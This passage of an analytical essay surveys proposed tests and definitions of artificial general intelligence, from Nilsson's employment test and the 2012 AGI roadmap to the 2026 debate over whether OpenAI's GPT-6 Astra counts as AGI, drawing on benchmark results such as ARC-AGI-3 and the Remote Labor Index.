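University marks are a weak test of general intelligence. From 2011 to 2016, researchers in Japan developed a system to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, using different programs for different subjects. By the end, it outscored about 80 percent of human candidates on a standard mock exam, although its builders said it did not understand what it read. Its marks were too low for the University of Tokyo but high enough for admission to many other universities.

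Davis, who had earlier assessed Cyc, explains why this can happen. People design exams to distinguish between human beings, so they assume that anyone taking them has the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner can reasonably assume that a student who solves a physics problem also knows that a dropped glass may break, but cannot safely assume the same of a machine.

Most ten-year-olds would fail the test, even though they have general intelligence. Many adults would also fail because they never had the schooling, although they can learn a wide range of other things.

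### The employment test

Under Nilsson's 2005 employment test, an AI is human-level if it can do the jobs people do for pay. He suggested taking the jobs from a list such as the one used by America's Job Bank, an online employment service. He also proposed measuring partial progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably, a measure the Foresight Institute quotes.

This is the most demanding of the four tests, but it does not require one system to do everything. A thousand specialised systems could pass it together, even if none of them could learn a second job. Nilsson was aware of this, and argued for reaching the goal with general-purpose systems that people could teach, rather than with special-purpose ones.

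Nilsson's measure of progress has the same problem. Suppose the list has 1,000 jobs and machines can do 200. If engineers build specialised machines for another 100, the score rises from 20 to 30 percent, although no machine has become more general. The score also depends on when someone writes the list. If people stop doing the first 200 jobs because machines have taken them over, a new list will contain only the other 800, and the original machines will score zero. Davis adds that a new technology often changes a whole process instead of doing the same tasks people did, so human jobs may not be the right unit of measurement.

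No person could pass the employment test either, since nobody can do thousands of different jobs. A machine that could learn as well as a dog would count as AGI by Voss's definition but would fail all four tests, because they test for human-level AI.

### The 2012 roadmap

Adams and his eleven co-authors, who included Goertzel, wanted to fill in the stages before human-level AI. Their roadmap grew out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They started from work by John Laird, one of Soar's designers, and Robert Wray, which set out eight characteristics that a suitable test should have:

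1. The environment is complex, with varied objects that affect one another.
2. It changes, and the agent cannot rely on a fixed library of things it may meet.
3. Patterns that matter for the task occur over both short and long periods.
4. Other agents affect how well the agent does.
5. Tasks can be complex, varied and new.
6. The agent's interactions with its environment and tasks are complex but limited.
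7. The agent has limited computing power.
8. The agent goes on existing for a long time.

Chess has almost none of these characteristics, while an ordinary kitchen has most of them. The roadmap also lists twelve requirements for the agent's design. The most important is that nobody should have to reprogram it for a new task. Laird and Wray had asked for a fixed structure, but Adams and colleagues allowed the structure to change as long as the agent made the changes itself. Another requirement, that the agent should "realize a symbol system", builds Newell and Simon's theory into the definition of success, although a test of what a system can do should not need to specify how it works inside.

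The article refers to seven scenarios but has headings for only six. The seventh seems to be Nilsson's goal, which is also on the article's map of milestones.

| Scenario | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Video games | Learn games its developers have not seen, using only the picture, sound and score |
| Preschool | Play with blocks and balls, talk and act out roles, as a robot or as a character in a virtual world |
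| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum, from picture books to criticising an author's decisions |
| Stories and scenes | Turn a story into a film sequence, or describe a film in words |
| School | Join a real high school class as a character on a large screen |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home |
| Employment | Learn any of the thousands of jobs people do |

Adams and colleagues placed these on a chart based on two theories of child development. They also listed 14 areas of ability, such as memory, planning and emotion, and suggested tasks for each. In one preschool task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. When Sam returns, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

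They recognised that a team could handle a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", their term for a collection of narrow programs with a simple controller that picks the right one. To make this harder, they proposed using a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks in a setting that nobody knows in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. Many of the tasks would also involve learning, so even a collection of separate programs would have to learn a good deal. A team with enough money could still prepare for preschools in general.

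The group could not agree on a definition of general intelligence, on which tasks mattered most, or on the order in which a system should acquire its abilities. Researchers in robotics and deep learning usually wanted to begin with perception and movement, while those who favoured logic preferred to begin with language and reasoning. The roadmap therefore lists milestones without putting them in order. The group doubted that any competition could cover the roadmap, because the rules would have to order the tasks and would drive away researchers who preferred a different order.

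Rohrer had pointed out that such disagreements also arise because researchers are tempted to recommend tests on which their own systems will do well.

Adams and colleagues nevertheless suggested how to interpret partial success. If one system did well in several scenarios, on tasks covering 25 percent of the areas of ability, its builders could claim interesting progress. At 50 percent they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 percent they would be close to the goal.

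### The argument that partial progress is hard to see

Goertzel had recently given a reason to doubt any such scale. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, noticed that for every intermediate test, some AGI researchers thought it captured the heart of the problem, while others thought a narrow program could get round it. They suspected that this was due to the nature of intelligence and not to a lack of ingenuity in designing tests. Their argument goes roughly like this:

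1. With limited computing power, human-level intelligence requires several processes that help one another, which is Goertzel's idea of cognitive synergy.
2. A system that lacks a few of these processes therefore loses far more than a few of its abilities. If ten are necessary, a system with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six might hardly work at all.
3. For any given task, somebody can build a program that is much simpler than those six processes and does the task better.
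4. On any intermediate test, a narrow program will therefore beat a partly built AGI.
5. So a project's lack of impressive results may not mean that it is on the wrong path.

They cited their experience with OpenCog to support the third premise. A component that has to work closely with many others needs more flexibility than one that works alone, so it takes longer to build.

A simple model shows how the second premise could be true. Suppose a mind needs ten components, and each kind of task uses a different set of five. There are 252 ways to choose five components from ten, so there are 252 kinds of task. A system can do a task only if it has all five components that the task uses.

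| Components finished | Kinds of task it can do | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 6 | 2% |
| 7 | 21 | 8% |
| 8 | 56 | 22% |
| 9 | 126 | 50% |
| 10 | 252 | 100% |

A system with six of its ten components finished would fail at nearly everything. The last two would add more than three quarters of the finished system's abilities.

The argument has a gap, because in the same model the number of tasks rises at every step. The team could therefore measure its progress by comparing each version with the one before, even if every version lost to narrow programs. A teacher can tell whether a child is improving at arithmetic even though the child always loses to a calculator. The conclusion follows only if the improvements are too small to detect, or if nobody can find the tasks that a partial system can already do.

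Goertzel and Wigmore compared an unfinished AGI to two thirds of a human brain, which they thought might not be much use. Evidence from brain injuries is less favourable to this view. In 1953 surgeons removed most of the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests. One could reply that his other abilities had developed while his memory still worked.

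A strong version of the second premise, that partly complete general intelligence is nearly useless, also makes it hard to see how animals could have evolved general intelligence in small steps. Each part may have been useful for something else first, but then researchers could test the parts for those uses too.

### Whether the argument protects failing projects

An obvious objection is that the argument would excuse almost any failure. Goertzel and Wigmore were developing OpenCog, which had few impressive results, and concluded that AGI developers "shouldn't worry all that much" about producing them. They denied wanting to avoid testing their software and said they would celebrate if anyone found a convincing measure of partial progress.

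There is no reason to doubt this, but their motives don't settle the matter. If six good components and six useless ones produce equally poor results, a funder cannot tell which project to support. The argument can explain why a good project looks bad, but it gives no reason to think a particular project is good.

Goertzel and Wigmore's argument would be more useful with a test. A team could build two or three of the components and check whether they perform better together than separately, or remove one from a working system and measure how much performance drops. If the components did not help one another on a small scale, that would be evidence against the design. Goertzel and Wigmore did not propose such a test, but it is consistent with their argument.

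Readers suggested other tests in the post's comments. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, wanted to examine how a system had learned to make coffee as well as whether it could. Goertzel answered that a developer could program in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually. Russell Wallace recommended a compound test of many tasks, and Goertzel replied that different weights for the tasks would rank different systems first, a problem that also affects the Legg-Hutter measure.

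The most interesting suggestion came from Josh Jordan, who asked about the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a long extract from Wikipedia. Compression depends on prediction. A program needs one bit to store a word to which it gave a probability of 1/2, but ten bits if it gave the word a probability of 1/1,024. Knowing more about the world improves the predictions and so shortens the file.

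Goertzel thought people could make small gains by adjusting existing compression programs and a humanlike mind would do very well, but there might be no feasible path between the two. Later work found such a path. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that language models improved steadily at predicting text as they grew and trained on more data. Better prediction generally came with a wider range of abilities. The models were too large to enter the Hutter Prize, which limits computing power and counts the size of the program, but text prediction, which the prize measures through compression, turned out to be a good measure of intermediate progress.

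### Steady gains on later tests

Language models also improved on tests of many separate abilities. Fortune (2026) describes a framework by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others that divides general intelligence into ten domains, based on a well-supported theory of human abilities. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent under this framework, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent. Goertzel and Wigmore thought intermediate results like these would be hard to get.

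The details count against them even more, because Hendrycks and his colleagues found that the models had a critical weakness in storing long-term memories, yet GPT-5 still did well in several other domains. A system can evidently lack one important part and still have many useful abilities, as Molaison did.

The evidence has also gone against the third premise, at least for language. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 beat most of the best systems on the academic tests OpenAI tried, including systems adapted to a particular test. Narrow programs still win in some areas, such as chess, but Goertzel and Wigmore's argument holds only if they win in every area.

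Their argument could still be correct for designs like OpenCog, because a hybrid whose parts depend on one another may well do badly until most of them work. A language model has no separate logic or memory component to finish, since training improves the whole network at once. Being unable to show progress would then be a disadvantage of one kind of design, not a property of general intelligence. A defender could also point out that companies train their models with the important tests in mind, so rising scores may overstate progress.

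### GPT-6 Astra and the old tests

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived. Neither specified a test or a definition. The AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed. It began by noting that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

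The comparison lists evidence from earlier GPT models, instead of results for Astra, for both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The direct evidence comes mostly from newer benchmarks. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on a test of using a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. None of these tests whether a robot can find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen. The AGI Society wrote that some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been directly evaluated on Astra.

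It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proposed proof and that Astra had then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof was still open to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society published its comparison. Crediting Astra with the other model's work would repeat the weakness of the employment test, which a collection of separate systems could pass.

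The result closest to the AGI researchers' original concerns came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player must explore each game, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. The task resembles the roadmap's video-game scenario. About 500 members of the public had played the games earlier, so ARC Prize could also compare how many actions people and machines needed.

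Astra received two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The difference lies mainly in what it could remember between moves:

| | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over | Notes that the model chooses to write | The model's hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Range across six levels of reasoning effort | 17.5% to 62.7% | 96.7% to 99.9% |

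In the standard setup, Astra, rather like Molaison, relied on its own notes to recover its earlier reasoning. That setup is the same for every company's models, so it gives the fairest comparison between them. The other setup is probably closer to how people play, since they do not lose their train of thought after every move. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 percent score. Both figures are accurate, but ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup too.

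Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels when its reasoning was preserved and its effort was set to the maximum. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. This slightly resembles the sudden improvement that Goertzel and Wigmore expected, but it occurred within single games and not in the overall scores.

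Astra wrote new tools for each game when ARC Prize let it run its own code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. The result looks like a big switch statement, but Astra wrote the narrow programs itself, which meets Adams and colleagues' requirement that the agent, not a programmer, make the changes needed for a new task.

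A narrow program that passed ARC-AGI-3 would be hard to build, because its developers would not know the hidden games in advance. But all the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures only a specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general.

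OpenAI's definition of AGI is closer to Nilsson's test, since it refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Its benchmark for such work, GDPval, uses tasks from 44 occupations, but in October EconoTimes (2026) noted that the company had not published a GDPval score for Astra.

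## Is general intelligence different in kind from narrow AI?

The AGI researchers set up their own conferences and journal because they did not expect even successful work on narrow AI to lead to general intelligence. Goertzel named this belief the core AGI hypothesis in his 2014 survey. It holds that creating and studying systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrower ones. In 2023, Goertzel wrote that AI researchers were still far from agreeing on the hypothesis. Most people at the AGI conferences had assumed some version of it in their work, but many newer enthusiasts, who had come to AGI because of neural networks, expected to reach general intelligence by improving existing systems step by step.

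The hypothesis concerns how people build and study such systems, so it does not require a sharp line between the systems themselves. Bridges come in every length, but beyond a certain length a plain beam cannot hold up its own weight, and engineers need a different design, such as a suspension bridge. AI systems could likewise come in every degree of generality, with the most general ones still requiring a different design.

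*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on an online forum, describes a stronger view held by some people. They believe that a system either has general intelligence or does not, and that any system with it works in a qualitatively different way from all those without it. Goertzel did not go this far, since he treated generality as a matter of degree.

The case for a separate field combined three claims: that general intelligence was achievable, that it needed its own designs, and that it needed its own field. Someone could accept only the first, expecting ordinary machine learning to produce AGI eventually, or accept the first two but think the large laboratories were the best place to develop the new designs.

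### Why narrow successes might not add up

The argument for separate designs is spread over several texts by Goertzel and his colleagues. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. A narrow system is good at its task mainly because its designers understood the task.
2. The system does not have that understanding itself, so it cannot use it to learn a different task.
3. The best way to build one ability alone is often very different from the best way to build it within a whole mind.
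4. Narrow systems will therefore not combine into a general one, however many of them there are.
5. Researchers who want general intelligence should design for it from the start.

The expert system MYCIN used rules that came from specialists in infectious disease, and it could not use them to learn anything about kidneys. Voss judged a system's generality by how well it could learn and improve new skills, rather than by how many it already had. The preface to the 2007 book quotes Marvin Minsky's complaint that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

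Pennachin and Goertzel accepted that solving narrow problems in isolation helps to some extent to build general intelligence, but thought it helped less than most researchers believed. A satnav illustrates their point. To find routes, it should probably represent a town as a network of junctions with a travel time for each road. A person who lives there also needs to remember which street floods, where a friend works and which café would suit a tired visitor. A mind has to represent the town in a way that serves all of these purposes, which may make it slower than the satnav at finding routes.

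The argument is weakest where it concludes that researchers need separate designs. Even if finished programs do not combine, the techniques behind them may still be useful in a general system. A bicycle wheel will not fit a lorry, but learning to make good bicycle bearings teaches something about lorries too. Pennachin and Goertzel appealed to "cognitive theory and practical experience" but did not show that narrow research produced few reusable techniques.

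### The case for the mainstream

Russell and Norvig's textbook praised AI for building on earlier theories and supporting its claims with theorems or experiments. This helps to defend narrow work, because researchers on narrow problems can find out sooner that they are wrong. A speech researcher could see a bad idea raise the error rate within weeks, while someone with a bad idea for a complete mind might work on it for twenty years and still be unable to tell whether the idea was wrong or the system was unfinished.

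The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to expect specialised work to lead to general intelligence. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he described one group of researchers working upwards from perception and movement and another working downwards from reasoning. He expected them to meet, like the two crews that built the first railway across the United States, and produce fully intelligent machines. On this view, nobody had to design the whole mind in advance, but the two halves had to fit together.

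In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their 2012 book, Wang and Goertzel argued that separate advances in narrow AI would not add up to general intelligence. They quoted Russell and Norvig's defence of the field and agreed that applied AI had achieved a good deal. But they thought the field was now so fragmented that its parts would be hard to combine, "if possible at all". They wrote that most AGI researchers believed nobody could build a general system by bundling special-purpose ones.

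Wang and colleagues added that dividing up the problem could make it harder. Researchers were by then studying how a system could learn throughout its life, learn from a single example, or transfer its learning to a new task, but mostly as separate topics. Wang and colleagues thought these topics would merge once researchers stopped modelling learning as a fixed procedure and let it depend on the system's entire experience.

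The charge that AI was fragmented was fair in 2012. People working on vision, speech and translation used different methods and went to different conferences. Specialised research later largely overcame this fragmentation. Within a few years, neural networks had taken over all three areas. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that they tested mainly on translation, and others soon used it for images, computer code and protein structures.

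The AGI field did not do much better at this. Wang and Goertzel considered it far less fragmented than mainstream AI, but wrote that it had no consensus on its exact aim or methods and was held together more or less by a "shared attitude". A programmer could not have put a useful piece of AIXI into NARS.

### What language models did to the argument

Large language models came out of mainstream machine learning. Their developers first train them on a single, narrow-looking objective, which is to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. But different texts call for very different knowledge:

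| Text so far | What helps to predict the next word |
|---|---|
| Two coffees at £3 each and a cake at £4 come to £ | Arithmetic |
| She left the ice cream in the sun, and an hour later it had | How ice cream behaves when it gets warm |
| Tom hid the key after Ana left, so Ana still thinks it is in the | What somebody else believes |

A network that has to predict trillions of words can reduce its errors by learning arithmetic, physics and psychology, even though nobody explicitly taught it these subjects. Willison (2026) quotes the novelist Robin Sloan, who contrasts language models with earlier systems. AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the image-recognition system AlexNet each had one purpose. Language models did too, but in Sloan's view the method and scale of their training had an unexpected result, and "generality has been achieved".

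The people who trained GPT-4 did not have to understand contract law for it to answer questions about contracts. This is a serious problem for the idea that a system built for one task must owe its competence to its designers' understanding of that task. The idea is partly right, because people wrote the training text and companies train their models on particular kinds of work, such as programming. But nobody specifically prepared the models for much of what they can do.

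Whether a system is general depends on what it can achieve with its outputs. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, describe ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. They are right about how it produces its output, but this does not make its abilities narrow. Everything a person does could also be described as moving muscles. A predicted word can be part of a poem, a proof or an instruction to a robot.

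Later evidence partly supports the claim that isolated abilities need different designs from general intelligence. Separate programs for grammar, facts and reasoning did not combine into a good language system, whereas training a single network on all of them at once produced one. But the transformer, a technique for one isolated task, was used in general systems with fairly modest changes, although Pennachin and Goertzel had expected researchers to have to reinvent most of their methods.

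As Wang and Goertzel predicted, bundling narrow systems has still not produced a general one. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) revives the idea, proposing to get the practical benefits of AGI from "societies" of specialised systems coordinated by software. But something has to decide which system should handle an unfamiliar problem, and what to do if none of them can. If a language model makes those decisions, the arrangement still depends on a fairly general system.

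In 2023 Goertzel acknowledged that part of his earlier verdict on emergentist systems was "not true anymore", since language models handled complex language well. But he kept the core hypothesis because he did not think language models were general.

### Whether language models are still narrow

Goertzel's reason was that the models were "closed-scope", limited to the kinds of task found on the internet and fairly small variations on them, whereas humanity keeps inventing new kinds of task. Much of what people now do online would have made no sense to anyone a hundred years ago, and Goertzel doubted that a language model could have come up with it.

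If this is right, language models do not test the core hypothesis, because they are only very large narrow systems. But Goertzel was partly comparing one model with the whole of humanity. Most people never invent a new kind of task either, yet they still count as generally intelligent. A fairer test would be to train a model only on pre-1900 text, then see how well it could learn later physics from a textbook, as a student does, and whether it could discover any of that physics on its own.

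Later results have made the idea of a closed scope harder to defend. Language models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they can produce things that were not in their training text. Mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof and developers can use these checks in training.

In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to each of five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News.

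Specialised models helped supply the protein sequences and choose candidates, so the general models did not do all the work. A human biologist would use similar software, and nobody would call the biologist a narrow system for it. Still, the result is partly evidence for narrow AI. Running the specialised models with and without GPT-6 on the same targets would show how much each contributed.

Paid work is a broader test. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

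A sixteenfold rise in about a year is very hard to reconcile with the view that language models were a dead end. The agent still fell short on nearly 60% of the projects, but each human result came from a professional in that kind of work, and no single freelancer could do every project. The index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, which excludes jobs such as nursing and plumbing.

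### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

People had been announcing AGI for some time before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *AGI is Here*, a forum post, called the models of its day "minimum viable AGI", meaning just general enough to deserve the name, although they lacked much of what people had expected. Todd disagreed in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that models from early 2026 were impressively general but not AGI by the most prominent definitions, because they were superhuman at some mental tasks but worse than almost everyone at others.

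Astra brought the argument to a much larger audience because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported that Brockman thought the model qualified as AGI. In another interview, which the AGI Society quotes, Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AI became general with the first large language models, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He argues that although these models could barely write a coherent paragraph, they were general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. He had made much the same case in 2023 with Peter Norvig, whose textbook had defended mainstream AI's turn to rigorous work on applications.

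Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, however, language is separable from other abilities, since some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such division between language and reasoning, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

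This explains well why one narrow objective led to so many abilities, and it separates breadth from level. But "complete" is too strong if it means that language is enough for everything else. Someone who has read every book about cycling will still fall off at first. Accepting any request is also different from being able to learn to carry it out, and the earliest models failed at most of what people asked them to do.

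Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that current systems learn too inefficiently. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest question. In his view, it would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason better. A child hears about 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, roughly 100,000 times as many.

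Part of the gap may be misleading, because a child also sees and touches things and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Bach has still identified a real weakness, but whether it counts against generality depends on how intelligence is defined. Wang defines intelligence as coping with limited resources, while Legg and Hutter's definition allows a wasteful system to be as intelligent as an economical one. Bach's objection therefore supports the claim that better designs must exist more strongly than the claim that today's systems are narrow.

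Goertzel had called GPT-5 Pro "a remarkable technical achievement" the year before, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*. He was similarly impressed by Astra but not persuaded. He told Musser that it did nothing he could not have done himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

The first part of this is an odd reason to withhold the name, because a machine that could do whatever a research mathematician can do, but faster, would be well past most people's idea of human-level AI. Goertzel presumably meant only the tasks he had given it. The lack of a creative spark is a more relevant complaint, because inventing new approaches is one way to go beyond what one has learned. But he did not propose a way to measure creativity, and most people would also fail if the standard were a major original idea.

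### Learning after training

A stronger objection concerns continual learning, which the philosopher Raphaël Millière names in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) as one of the abilities that AI may still need. A person keeps learning from experience without forgetting earlier lessons, but ChatGPT does not directly update its main connection strengths during use. An overview from the engineering association IEEE also lists continual learning, lasting memory and reasoning about causes among the problems that people most often say larger models alone will not solve.

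If a new employee and a language model start work in the same office, after six months the employee will know which customers hate phone calls and will be noticeably better at the job. The model can keep notes about the customers and read them before each task, which may work just as well for facts. Notes are less likely to work for a skill that is hard to write down, such as judging from a few words when a customer is about to leave.

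*A Definition of AGI* warns that a system may pass broad tests with "compensatory strategies" that hide a missing ability, and keeping notes may be one such strategy. But a person with a poor memory who keeps excellent notes can still learn a great deal. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also show that a model can work out new rules as it plays, without any change to its connection strengths. So the models do learn new things in Voss's sense, but much of this learning is lost after the task unless somebody, or the model itself, writes it down.

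How continual learning is solved matters more for the core hypothesis than the argument about names. If companies solve it by adjusting current methods, the claim that AGI needs its own kind of design will have little support left. If it requires something very different, such as the network Voss wanted that keeps reorganising itself, the AGI researchers will have been right about one important part of the problem.

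### Why the participants could not settle it

Brockman's critics mostly objected to the lack of a standard. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that high test scores cannot by themselves show that a system has crossed into "a fundamentally different category of intelligence". She therefore did not think Astra had achieved AGI. Her reasoning also makes it hard to show that any system has, or that such a category exists. Toby Walsh proposed a simpler test, and was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

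Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had already listed ten very different tasks and agreed that a system that could do eight of them would provide strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society included this list in its comparison because Marcus had referred to it when replying to NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang's announcement. A team could in principle prepare for ten tasks that it knows in advance, but the tasks are so varied that this would take a lot of work.

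OpenAI's definition of AGI leaves out generality. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) contrasts this with Goertzel's 2014 survey, which explicitly emphasised generality. Hanna and Bender mention a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that used an even less relevant standard, whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. A narrow system that made enough money would meet that standard.

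Even by the standard of economically valuable work, Brockman's claim looks premature. In Anthropic's comparison, Astra scored about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, half of Fable 5.2's score. The comparison comes from a competitor and covers only freelance projects. But OpenAI's definition requires doing better than people at most work, and neither model was close to that on this index.

Unlike Brockman, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here or at least close. He saw no significance in declaring that AGI had been reached, and said people at OpenAI talked more about a continuous ramp towards superintelligence. Walsh agreed that AGI was a marketing term, but added that OpenAI needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

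The steady improvement that Altman described is evidence against the binary view of general intelligence. If generality arrived all at once, people should be able to say roughly which model had it first. But candidates range from the early language models to Astra, and many researchers would choose none of them. Wang considers any announcement that AGI has arrived only a personal opinion, because researchers have not agreed on what AGI is.

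### Its own designs and its own field

Researchers outside the AGI conferences also doubted existing methods. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three quarters of respondents to a survey by AAAI, the main American AI association, agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the same about language models. Many mainstream researchers thus accepted that general intelligence might need new designs, without concluding that it needed a separate field.

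It is hard to say whether events since then have proved them wrong, because companies made their models larger while also training them to reason at length and adding tools, memory and software that lets them plan and act over many steps. A supporter of cognitive architectures could see these additions as a gradual return to the designs of Soar or CogPrime. But developers added them to a network that could already do many kinds of tasks, and did not need to work out in advance how every process in a mind would fit together. That is closer to what the mainstream expected than to Goertzel's plan.

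The goal of building AGI may have mattered more than the AGI community's designs for it. DeepMind took its goal from that community, and OpenAI also set out to build AGI when it began in 2015. Both used mainstream methods, but a laboratory pursuing general intelligence could justify projects that specialists would have seen as failures.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Alec Radford and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-2 on tasks for which it had received no special training. It scored 11.5 on the BLEU scale for translating French into English, while the best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random. OpenAI built a larger model the following year, though these results would have given a team that cared only about translation or summaries little reason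 to do so.
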